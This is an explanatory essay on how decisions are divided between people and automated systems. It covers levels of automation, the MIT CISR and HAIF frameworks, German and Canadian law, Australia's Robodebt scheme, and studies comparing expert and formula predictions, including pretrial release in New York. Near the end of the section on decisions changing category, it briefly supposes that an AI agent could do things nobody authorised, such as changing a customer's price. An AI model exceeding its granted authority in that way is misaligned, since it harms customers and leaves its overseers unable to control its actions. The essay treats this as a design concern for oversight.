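# Dividing decisions between people and machines: the kinds of decision, the criteria and the borderline cases

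## Kinds of decision, parts of a decision and degrees of handing over

Computer systems now make, or help to make, many decisions that people used to make alone, such as calculating welfare payments, filtering e-mail, scoring loan applications and braking cars. The psychologist Paul Fitts took up the question of how to divide decisions between people and machines in 1951, before most of these systems existed, under the name of function allocation, as *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019) recounts. The 2019 paper separates the question of which tasks machines do well from the question of what role people want them to play. People may want a machine to have no role in a task even if it would do the task well.

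Writers classify decisions in many ways, and no classification is standard. One useful scheme combines several older ones into three groups: decisions people already leave to automated systems, decisions professionals and policymakers might hand over, and decisions people keep because the answer is subjective, emotional or ethical. The groups overlap considerably.

### Three groups of decision

Decisions already left to automated systems are called algorithmic, data-driven or autonomous. An algorithmic decision follows a fixed procedure that people wrote in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. A data-driven decision is based on patterns that a system has learned from past cases. The European Commission's *Commission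 Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe a spam filter that developers train on e-mails people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and that then classifies new mail by the patterns it found. An autonomous decision is one that a system makes and carries out without prior human approval, as when a self-driving car changes speed in traffic.

European law makes a distinction similar, but not identical, to the one between algorithmic and data-driven decisions. The EU's AI Act excludes from its definition of an AI system any program that only executes rules defined by people. Yet the Commission's non-binding guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI. Human experts supplied all the knowledge in those programs, but the programs inferred conclusions from it. The guidelines also exclude a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature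 from last week's average, although its forecast is based only on past data.

The middle group contains professional and policy decisions. A doctor who decides whether a lump needs a biopsy makes a professional decision, because it concerns a particular case and requires trained expertise, often under a licence and a duty of care. A town council that sets the speed limit outside schools makes a policy decision, because it fixes the rule for all future drivers.

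The philosopher Atay Kozlovski gives examples of the remaining group. Whether to become a musician or an accountant is a subjective question, because the answer depends on how much the person values artistic pleasure and a secure income. Whom to marry is an emotional question. Whether scarce health resources should go to the worst-off patients or to those who would benefit most is an ethical question, and Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, doubts that it always has an objective answer. All three are value-laden, because their answers depend on what matters and how much, not only on what is true. People usually keep such decisions, but researchers have begun to try machines even on advance care planning, in which people settle what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025)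 explores an AI agent that acts as the patient's proxy in such planning, and classes the decision as both high-risk and highly subjective.

These labels describe different aspects of a decision. "Algorithmic" and "data-driven" describe how a system produces an answer, while "autonomous" describes whether anybody has to approve the answer first. "Professional" refers to who has the training to make the decision, and "policy" to how far it applies beyond the case at hand. "Subjective", "emotional" and "ethical" describe what the decision depends on. One decision can therefore carry several labels. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. The refusal is data-driven if the software learned from earlier borrowers, and autonomous if the letter goes out before anyone at the bank has read it. A loan officer might once have made the same refusal using professional judgment. The refusal also depends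 on a policy decision about how much risk the bank will accept, which involves values.

The groups also do not correspond to how much is at stake. Kozlovski points out that automated systems already trade stocks, assess borrowers and drive cars, so machines are not limited to small decisions such as which toothpaste to buy. He also rejects a division between personal and impersonal decisions. If there were a correct answer to which job suits someone best, he argues, it would be absurd for that person to ignore it merely because the matter is personal.

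### The parts of one decision

Consider a judge who must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. No court has yet found this person guilty of the charge, and the trial may be months away. A defendant who goes free may fail to come back, or may commit an offence in the meantime. One who stays in jail loses months of liberty, and perhaps a job, and may turn out to be innocent. The law differs from place to place, but the judge's decision has roughly seven parts: framing the question, predicting, listing the options, weighing the outcomes, choosing, acting and answering for the result. (Herbert Simon's better-known division into phases is coarser.)

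Framing comes first and is easy to overlook. "Will this person return to court?" and "Will this person commit a crime?" are different questions, and a defendant may look safe on one and risky on the other. People other than the judge can do the framing. A legislature does some of it when it writes the grounds for detention, and if the court uses a risk score, so does whoever chose which past outcomes the score should predict. In *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support*, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp trace the process from selecting data and a method to interpreting a result and acting on it. They argue that the researchers, data scientists, businesses and governments involved all share responsibility for the outcome.

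The next part is the prediction, an estimate of something the judge does not know, such as a 15 per cent chance that the defendant will miss the hearing. Algorithms already help judges make such estimates, and Kozlovski lists the risk of reoffending among their uses. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp insist that the patterns behind these figures are only statements of probability. A person still has to interpret them. The judge also needs a list of options, because the figure alone does not settle whether to release or detain the defendant. In many courts there are more than these two options, often including release with a duty to report to an officer or with an electronic tag. Such conditions can change the prediction, so the process may move back and forth between predicting and listing options.

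Values enter most plainly in the weighing. If the harm of holding the defendant until trial counts as 1, a judge who thinks a missed hearing is five times as bad compares 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 with 1 and releases the defendant. A judge who thinks it is ten times as bad gets 1.5 and detains the defendant. In general, if *D* is the harm of detention and *F* is the harm of a missed hearing, release does less expected harm when the probability of a missed hearing is below *D*/*F*. That threshold is 20 per cent for the more lenient judge and 10 per cent for the stricter one. Few judges calculate like this, and the calculation leaves out a great deal, including the risk of new offences. But it shows how two people can accept the same prediction and reach opposite decisions without either having made a mistake of fact.

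Lawmakers often deliberately leave the decision-maker to weigh the relevant factors, and lawyers call this freedom discretion. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, words such as "may", or a test such as the "public interest", signal that the decision-maker must decide how much weight to give each factor as well as establish the facts.

Choosing an outcome and acting on it are separate parts of a decision, though they look like one event in a courtroom, where the judge announces the outcome and signs the order. When a machine takes part, a program can fill in and transmit an order that a person chose, or choose an outcome that a person then carries out.

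The person who answers for the result may have had no other part in the decision. If the defendant disappears, somebody has to explain why he was free, and if he appeals against detention, somebody has to give reasons for it. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) advises that a law which lets a system make a government decision must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility. The law then typically treats that person, usually a minister or the head of an agency, as having made the decision, even though they may never have seen the file. The same office's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) covers what happens when an official replaces the system's decision, including whether the replacement is open to merits review, in which a reviewer considers afresh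 what the right decision would be.

A machine can take over one part of a decision and leave the rest to people. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb cite the spreadsheet as a precedent. Before the late 1970s, bookkeepers spent much of their time recomputing figures whenever data or assumptions changed. Software took over that task, and accountants and analysts became far more productive at the rest of their work. A risk score similarly handles one part of a judge's decision, but a judge who relies on the score may not notice how much it also frames the decision.

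Engineers have long divided work in a similar way. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens with four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. The four match the middle of the judge's decision fairly well, but the scheme has no separate function for framing the question or answering for the result, and it treats weighing as part of selecting a decision. That may do little harm for a pilot or a plant operator, whose goal is usually clear, but it matters more in a courtroom.

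### Degrees of handing over

The kind of decision is separate from the degree to which people hand it over. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) open *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* with an imagined user called Maya. Her AI agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a dinner, and she approves all four with a tap. She hesitates when the same agent offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust the schedule of her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. She could presumably have approved these with a tap too, but they are a different kind of decision.

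According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), designers traditionally gave a task either to the person or to the machine, and intermediate levels of automation came into discussion later. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues adapted a five-level scale from the work of Endsley and Kiris for a survey of software developers. The scale orders the levels by who decides and who acts. The right-hand column below applies it to the release hearing.

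| Level | Person | Machine | In the release hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides and acts | No role | The judge reads the file and decides alone |
| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests | A program recommends release; the judge decides and writes the order |
| 3. Consensual | Decides; must approve | Acts after approval | The program prepares the order, which takes effect only when the judge signs |
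| 4. Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts | The program issues the order, and it stands unless the judge stops it |
| 5. Full automation | No role | Decides and acts | The program issues the order and no judge looks at it |

Two of the steps matter more than the others. Between levels 2 and 3, the system goes from only advising to producing the document or carrying out the task, which Choudhuri and colleagues call the action boundary. Between levels 3 and 4, the decision-making boundary, the person's sign-off becomes optional, so the system starts to decide. If a judge doesn't get to every file on a busy morning, the unread files wait at level 3, but at level 4 the system decides them without the judge's sign-off.

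The European Commission's guidelines draw the line at nearly the same point. A hiring system that proposes a candidate for people to evaluate makes a recommendation, which becomes a decision if the employer's process applies it automatically. But the guidelines define a decision as the product of a fully automated process without any human intervention, so they have no separate category for the veto at level 4.

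A single scale gives one level to the whole task, although the parts of a decision may sit at different levels. Choudhuri and colleagues accept this drawback so that they can compare very different tasks. In the release hearing, the program may compute the forecast with nobody checking it (level 5), suggest an outcome that the judge is free to ignore (level 2), and play no role in framing the question or answering for the result (level 1). A court could truthfully call such a program advisory even though the court had handed the prediction over completely. For a similar reason, Wheeler and colleagues treat delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, so that someone may give a system most of the work and still make the final decision. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose view *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* also reports, goes further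 and argues that high automation can coexist with high human control.

### Automation and autonomy

The five levels measure automation, which is different from technical autonomy. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, found that the literature sometimes used the two terms interchangeably. They use automation to describe who does what, and technical autonomy to describe how independently the system does its share.

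Their ladder of automation resembles the scale above, but it omits the purely human level and splits the top level in two, ranking a system that acts and then informs someone below one that acts and informs nobody. The split is useful because a judge who learns of an order the next day can still try to undo it.

They rate a system's autonomy on five levels by asking whether an observer can trace how it gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the system can learn from experience, and whether it can widen its own sources of data, for instance by connecting to other systems. A simple calculator is at the first level. The second level covers systems with hidden steps but fixed results, the third covers systems whose results vary, and the fourth covers systems that learn. The fifth covers learning systems with access to fresh data from the internet.

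A system's automation and autonomy can vary independently. All the self-driving cars in Simmler and Frischknecht's example are fully automated, but one follows predefined rules while another learns and exchanges data with other agents. A diagnostic program that learns from every case but only suggests diagnoses to the physician is high in autonomy and low in automation. More automation leaves people with less control over what happens and makes responsibility harder to assign, while more autonomy makes it harder to explain afterwards why the system acted as it did.

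Real systems do not always fit neatly on the ladder of autonomy, as Simmler and Frischknecht partly concede when they call their yes-or-no questions a simplification. They put machine learning on the fourth level, but by their own questions a risk score that developers train once and then freeze belongs on the second level at most, because it learns nothing more in court and always gives the same figure for the same defendant. A data-driven decision therefore need not come from a highly autonomous system. The word "autonomy" also has different meanings. The European Commission's guidelines use it for a system's independence from human involvement, which is closer to what Simmler and Frischknecht call automation. Similarly, an autonomous decision in the ordinary sense, one that a system makes and carries out without prior approval, is in their terms a highly automated decision. An unsupervised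 payment formula can produce such a decision, even though it has very little autonomy in the technical sense.

### Three views of where to draw the line

Simmler and Frischknecht acknowledge that their levels cannot be used to determine whether a task suits automation. There are three main views on that question.

One way to classify decisions is by structure and risk, that is, by whether a definite procedure exists for reaching the answer and how much harm a mistake would do. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, proposes taking people out of quick, standardised and frequent decisions in which an error does little damage, and keeping them involved in complex ones with uncertain outcomes and serious ethical issues. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, turns a similar idea into a table. The table also covers how easily someone can verify the output and how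 well the system has done on that type of task before.

On a rival view, what matters is whether the person or the machine gets the answer right more often. *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, says that if an AI were demonstrably better than a human at diagnosing cancer from a test result, a patient would want the AI.

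The same post denies that this reasoning applies to justice, which leads to the view that people should keep value-laden decisions however good the machine's record is. This view separates decisions that depend only on what is true from those that also depend on what matters. Schneier treats whether a tumour is cancerous as a question of fact, but leaves it to people to decide what the right thing to do is. The release hearing involves both kinds of question. A program might forecast whether the defendant will come back, but the judge would still have to decide how much risk of a missed hearing justifies keeping an unconvicted person in jail.

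## Sorting decisions by structure and risk

Those who sort decisions by structure and risk want to give machines the well-defined decisions where a mistake would do little harm, and leave the rest to people. If a decision is well defined, someone can write down the procedure and test it. If an error would do little harm, a company can wait to discover it afterwards. But a programmer can do little with a problem that nobody knows how to define, and someone should catch a ruinous mistake before it takes effect.

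### From programmed to structured decisions

In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. In his definition, quoted in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971), decisions are programmed to the extent that they are repetitive and routine and an organisation has worked out a definite procedure for them. They are nonprogrammed to the extent that they are novel, unstructured and consequential. Simon meant these as the two ends of a continuum.

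Simon gave several reasons why a decision might have no ready procedure. The problem may be new, its structure may be elusive or complex, or the decision may be so important that it deserves individual treatment. Importance differs from the other reasons because an important decision can still be easy to write a rule for. A bank could write a rule for closing branches, such as two years of losses in a row, and its directors might still insist on discussing every closure. Simon's distinction therefore combines whether a procedure exists with how much a mistake would matter. Later writers measure the two separately.

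Simon also divided decision-making into phases. In the intelligence phase (he borrowed the word from the military), people search for conditions that call for a decision. In the design phase they invent and analyse possible courses of action, and in the choice phase they select one. Each phase can contain smaller decisions with phases of their own.

Gorry and Morton of MIT combined the two ideas. They replaced "programmed" and "nonprogrammed" with "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted words that referred to the problem rather than the computer. In their scheme, a decision is fully structured if rules exist for all three phases, semi-structured if rules exist for only one or two, and unstructured if rules exist for none.

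Their example of a fully structured decision is reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are all predictable. Suppose a shop sells 2,000 lamps a year, or 8 on each of 250 working days, and delivery takes 5 days. It will sell 40 lamps while it waits, so the rule for the intelligence phase is to reorder when stock falls to 40. For the design phase there is a standard formula, the economic order quantity:

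*Q* = √(2*DS*/*H*)

Here *D* is yearly demand, *S* is the cost of placing an order and *H* is the cost of keeping one lamp in stock for a year. If an order costs $20 and storage costs $2 per lamp, *Q* is √(2 × 2,000 × 20 / 2), or 200 lamps. The shop then orders ten times a year for $200 and holds 100 lamps on average for another $200. Any other order size would raise the $400 total, because the increase in either storage or ordering costs would exceed the saving on the other. The formula gives one answer, so there is nothing left to decide in the choice phase.

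A decision's structure does not depend on how senior the decision-maker is. Choosing where to build a factory is a strategic matter for top management, but Gorry and Morton classed it as largely structured because economic models could more or less settle it. They classed job-shop scheduling, the daily choice of which job goes on which machine, as unstructured because there was no good automatic method for it in 1971.

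Gorry and Morton also expected the line between structured and unstructured decisions to move. In earlier years, a well-paid middle manager decided when to reorder stock, and his skill noticeably affected the company's profits. By 1971, a formula did this better for standard items, on average, than most people. Gorry and Morton thought more decisions would become structured as analysts studied them, but that managers would still have work because there were ten new problems for every one solved. "Unstructured" therefore describes how well people currently understand a decision, and a decision that needs a manager today may not need one in ten years.

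In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work more finely, into the four functions described earlier, from acquiring information to carrying out the decision. The lamp shop could automate each function to a different degree. Scanners might count the stock and software might forecast sales unsupervised, while the program would only suggest a supplier and would send the order only after the buyer signed off.

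The model was meant to give an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. Its main criteria are the effects of automation on the human operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, rather than structure or risk. The reliability of the automation and the severity of a bad outcome are secondary. So a perfectly structured function might still be a poor choice for automation if the person who must take over in a breakdown would get out of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, doubt that models of this type describe what operators do in complex systems, and complain of a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and observations of real work.

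### Two current versions

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, treats Simon's two ingredients separately, as ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to reverse. Combining them gives four types of decision, which the briefing illustrates with examples from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents at work in early 2026.

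Routine decisions are low in ambiguity and risk, and companies can automate them. At One NZ, an agent turns a marketer's request into a database query that selects a group of customers, cutting the time needed by 60 per cent. Exploratory decisions, such as thinking up a marketing campaign, are ambiguous but low in risk. An agent produces ideas and drafts, and the marketing team chooses among them and can correct mistakes before they do harm.

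Strategic decisions are both ambiguous and high-risk. At One NZ, for example, an AI agent recommends how to manage power use when balancing demand and capacity in the network, but people lead the decision because it trades reliability against cost and customers' experience. Consequential decisions are clear but high-risk. One NZ lets agents make some of these, such as upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket. The company's leaders first set limits, including a rule that agents must never get a price wrong for a customer, and then introduced the agents to small groups of customers.

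This last type departs from the simple version of the view. Upgrades are risky to get wrong, but One NZ automates them anyway, reasoning that having a person answer every request would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Under the matrix, a company can automate a risky decision if the decision has low ambiguity, the company adds guardrails and somebody watches for exceptions. High risk mainly changes how closely people supervise.

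*HAIF* puts each task in one of four tiers, using a table that also considers how easy the work is to check and the AI's record on the task. At tier 1, a person does the work with help from AI. At tier 2, the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At tier 3, people check only a sample afterwards, starting at 20 per cent if the team has no earlier data. At tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and do occasional audits. *HAIF* rules out AI entirely for some work.

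| Structure | Ease of checking | Record on this task | Error costs little | Error costs a moderate amount | Error costs a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
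| Low structure or hard to check | | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

The table leaves out some combinations, such as a well-structured, easily checked task on which the AI's record is still emerging. But according to the right-hand column, a person reviews everything before delivery if an error would have very serious consequences, however good the AI's record is.

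One NZ's plan upgrade shows how far the two schemes can differ. In the matrix it is a consequential decision, so the agent acts and people handle exceptions. Under *HAIF* it would probably score high on structure, and also on ease of checking, because a program can compare the price charged with the price list. But a wrong price has financial, legal and reputational consequences, which the framework counts as high. So even if the agent's record is mature, the upgrade goes to tier 2 and an employee has to review each one, which causes the delay One NZ wanted to avoid.

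If the company rated the consequences as moderate instead, the same upgrade would move to tier 3 and employees would check only a sample. Either rating is defensible. Overcharging one customer $10 a month is a small mistake and easy to refund, but software tends to repeat its errors, and the same error across 50,000 accounts would overcharge customers by $500,000 a month. Neither scheme specifies whether to rate a single error or all its repetitions together.

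The schemes also differ on the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. The matrix would class it as strategic because it is ambiguous and the stakes are high. AI could then gather information and recommend an outcome, as long as people framed the question and were accountable for the result. The other scheme would rule out any use of AI, even a risk score, because the decision has little agreed structure and an error would do serious harm.

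There is little evidence yet that either scheme leads to better decisions. MIT CISR drew its matrix from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The figures from One NZ cover speed and volume (agents resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app) but not error rates, so they cannot show whether the company sorted its decisions well. *HAIF* gives an invented example of a software team but no field trial, and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates.

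### Structure and risk in law

German law sorts decisions by structure, while Canadian rules sort them by risk. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Lexmea online edition) covers administrative acts, which are binding official decisions in individual cases, such as permits. An authority may fully automate such a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is leeway in choosing what to do once a case meets the legal conditions. A margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is leeway in deciding whether a case meets a condition, as when examiners decide whether an answer deserves a pass.

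The same test applies to notices about Germany's broadcasting contribution, which funds public radio and television. The responsible broadcaster may fully automate these notices where there is neither discretion nor a margin of judgment, under *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, as published on Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's official law portal.

According to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024), a federal law of 2016 was the turning point for fully automated administrative acts, and most German states have since adopted section 35a. Tax and social-security law set a different condition, allowing full automation unless something about the individual case gives an official reason to handle it. This sorts individual cases rather than kinds of decision, so a tax office can let software assess most returns and set aside the unusual ones, provided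 a person or a system notices them.

Canada's federal government starts with the possible harm. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it produces an automated decision system, and to publish the result. The Secretariat's current questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the score determines the system's impact level. The levels differ in how reversible the effects are and how long they are likely to last, from reversible and brief at the lowest level to irreversible and perpetual at the highest.

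The level determines which safeguards the department must apply. The directive had four levels when it was first issued in 2019. A system could decide without direct human involvement at the lower two, but a person had to make the final decision at the upper two. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover systems that only support a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, as well as those that fully automate it.

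The two approaches can give opposite results. A disability payment might have to stop, by law, as soon as the recipient's savings pass a fixed sum. That decision involves no discretion, so section 35a would let a computer make it if another provision allowed it, even if the recipient then could not pay the rent. A Canadian assessment would give weight to the effect on the person's health and finances. Conversely, a small grant that an official "may" award for a street party is discretionary, so section 35a rules out full automation, although very little depends on the decision.

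### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when an agency treats a disputed question as arithmetic. People on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's records covered much longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme compared the two sets of figures. If they did not match and the person had not supplied payslips or other evidence, it spread the tax office's figure evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the average.

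A simplified example shows the fault. Suppose support is $600 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight before the payment falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports that she has earned nothing and receives the full $600 each time. Then she finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. She earns $26,000 over the year and owes nothing.

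Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned $1,000 in each, including those when she had no job. On that figure, her support should have been lower by half of $850, or $425. Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt comes to $5,525. The arithmetic is correct, but the law made her entitlement depend on her income in each fortnight, which cannot be worked out from an annual total unless she earned the same amount all year.

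The government's use of averages also raised the legal question of whether it could claim a debt on that basis and leave the recipient to disprove it. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way had no valid basis. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and put the total wrongly claimed at no less than A$1.763 billion, from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging could not establish how much.

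Supporters of sorting by structure and risk can fairly answer that Robodebt broke their rule. Many patterns of work can produce the same annual total, so the data did not determine whether someone owed a debt, and a false debt can seriously harm someone who lives on benefits. The decision therefore belonged in the ambiguous, high-risk corner of the matrix. But an official who saw only an annual figure, a published rate and a division by 26 could have called it routine in good faith. The classification depends on how someone has already framed the question, and Robodebt's mistake was in that framing.

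The German test might not have caught the mistake either. Whether a person has been overpaid is normally a question of fact and law that involves no discretion, but the facts may still be unknown. The two extra criteria in *HAIF* look more useful. Staff could have verified the averaged figures against payslips, and a rule that a system must build a record under full human review would have required them to compare a number of averaged debts with real fortnightly earnings before sending out the rest. People with irregular work would soon have shown up in that comparison.

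### When decisions change category

A decision can also change category after somebody has classified it correctly. One NZ treats balancing its network as a strategic decision that people should lead. Yet it has gradually given its network agents more closed-loop automation, where the system measures, acts and adjusts without waiting for a person. Its marketing teams used to ask agents for draft content and now develop campaigns that agents run from start to finish, adapting to customers' behaviour as they go. MIT CISR describes this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions that raises new questions about governance. Under the matrix, people should take a firmer lead as the risk rises, but here the agents are also becoming more independent.

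This may be the progress that Gorry and Morton predicted. The engineers may now understand power management well enough for rules to do what once took judgment, as happened with stock control. Or the agents may have caused no visible trouble, and people may have stopped watching as closely. The growth of automation looks the same in both cases. MIT CISR expects teams to give agents more autonomy as they gain confidence in them, but confidence can grow for either reason.

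Some rules provide for reassessment over time. The Canadian directive requires departments to review an assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. *HAIF* recommends at least three work cycles without a critical error before a task rises from tier 1 to tier 2, five before tier 3 and eight before tier 4. Demotion is quicker because any team member can trigger it without formal approval.

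Eight clean cycles may still be weak evidence that an AI is reliable. Suppose an AI produces 50 outputs per cycle at tier 3 and people check a fifth of them. After eight cycles they have checked 80 of its 400 outputs. If the AI makes a critical error in one output in 500, the chance that none of the 80 contains one is 0.998⁸⁰, or about 85 per cent. Unless automated checks or complaints reveal an error, the team will probably promote the AI to tier 4. However, the table reserves that tier for work in which errors do little harm.

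Tier 4 and One NZ's guardrails also rest on the assumption that a system with limited authority will stay within its limits. This was hardly an issue for Simon's programmed decisions, since a reordering formula can only produce a number. An agent that plans its own steps and uses other software can do much more, including things nobody authorised. A company like One NZ would be safer giving the agent no means of altering a price than instructing it not to, but the company would then have to find and close every other route by which the agent could change a bill.

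## Giving each decision to whoever makes it better

Sorting decisions by structure and risk requires describing each one first, and the description can be wrong, as it was in Robodebt. The rival view relies on measured results instead, and gives each decision to whoever gets it right more often. It reserves no kind of decision for people or machines on principle, so a clerk who sorts post better than a program should keep the job, even though the work is routine.

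Giving each decision to whoever makes it better requires a way to tell which decisions were right. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was correct, but no comparable test exists for a prison sentence or moral advice. Researchers who compare people with machines on those decisions have therefore had to measure something else.

### Experts against formulas

Fitts and nine co-authors drew up the best-known early comparison in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. The Fitts list, as people now call it, has eleven entries:

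| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Reacting quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
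| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do later, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills also mattered. Their advice was therefore more cautious than a literal reading of the list, which would have a designer automate everything on the right and leave the rest to people. In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all. Some entries are out of date. The list assigns inductive reasoning to people, but a spam filter now gets from examples to a general rule, which is inductive reasoning of a kind.

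Judgment, the last entry on the people's side, was challenged three years after the report. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with a formula's, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a student would pass a course. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

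Later research mostly supported him. Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula did clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the expert in 6 to 16 per cent, while the two performed about equally well in the rest. More experienced experts did no better against the formula. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though an interview gave them more information.

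Most of these formulas were simple, often a weighted sum of a few facts. They did well largely because they were consistent. A parole officer may treat an old conviction as serious on Monday and dismiss it on Tuesday. The formula gives it the same weight on both days, and that weight is usually based on the outcomes of many earlier cases.

A little algebra shows how much inconsistency can cost. Suppose an expert's forecasts behave like a formula plus a random error that varies from case to case. If the formula alone has a correlation of *r* with the true outcomes, and the errors have nothing to do with those outcomes, the expert's correlation is

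*r* × *s*/√(*s*² + *e*²)

*s* is the standard deviation of the formula's forecasts, and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors. If *r* is 0.5 and the errors vary as much as the forecasts, the expert's correlation falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A formula that only copies an expert's habits can forecast better than the expert because it leaves out the errors. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called this judgmental bootstrapping.

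The argument fails if the apparent errors are really knowledge. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. So experts should sometimes overrule formulas. The practical question is whether they can tell a decisive fact, like the broken leg, from a detail that only seems important.

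A more elaborate machine does not always do better. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk, uses more than 130 variables, which its vendor keeps secret. American courts have consulted it on more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. Yet Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found it no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula using only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions nearly matched it. Someone who wants to choose by results can accept this finding, which counts against buying COMPAS and perhaps in favour of the simpler formula.

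### Pretrial release in New York

Decisions about release before trial suit this kind of comparison because the judge's legal task is often little more than a forecast. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The working paper *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them before trial, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date.

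The researchers set some of the records aside for a final check and trained a program on 443,751 of the others. They used gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs included the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. The program estimated each defendant's probability of missing court. The researchers tested it on 110,938 cases it had not been trained on.

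For the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, the program predicted a 62.6 per cent chance of missing a court date. Judges had released nearly half of these defendants, and 56.3 per cent of those released did miss court.

That alone doesn't show that the judges were wrong, since a lenient judge might accept the risk knowingly. It also leaves out the defendants who stayed in jail. A court learns whether a defendant would come back only if a judge releases them, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants look identical in the records, and a judge releases one group and jails the other. Of the released group, 15 miss court. The jailed group might have missed court more often, because the judge may have jailed them for something she noticed in the courtroom, such as contempt for the proceeding. If 40 of them would have missed court, a program that released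 them would do much worse than we would predict from the released group.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing judges. In New York, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers began with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and asked whom a stricter judge should jail next. The stricter judges jailed an extra 13 per cent of all defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. Had they jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3 per cent. This comparison requires no guesses about unknown outcomes, because it only involves jailing people whom a judge had released.

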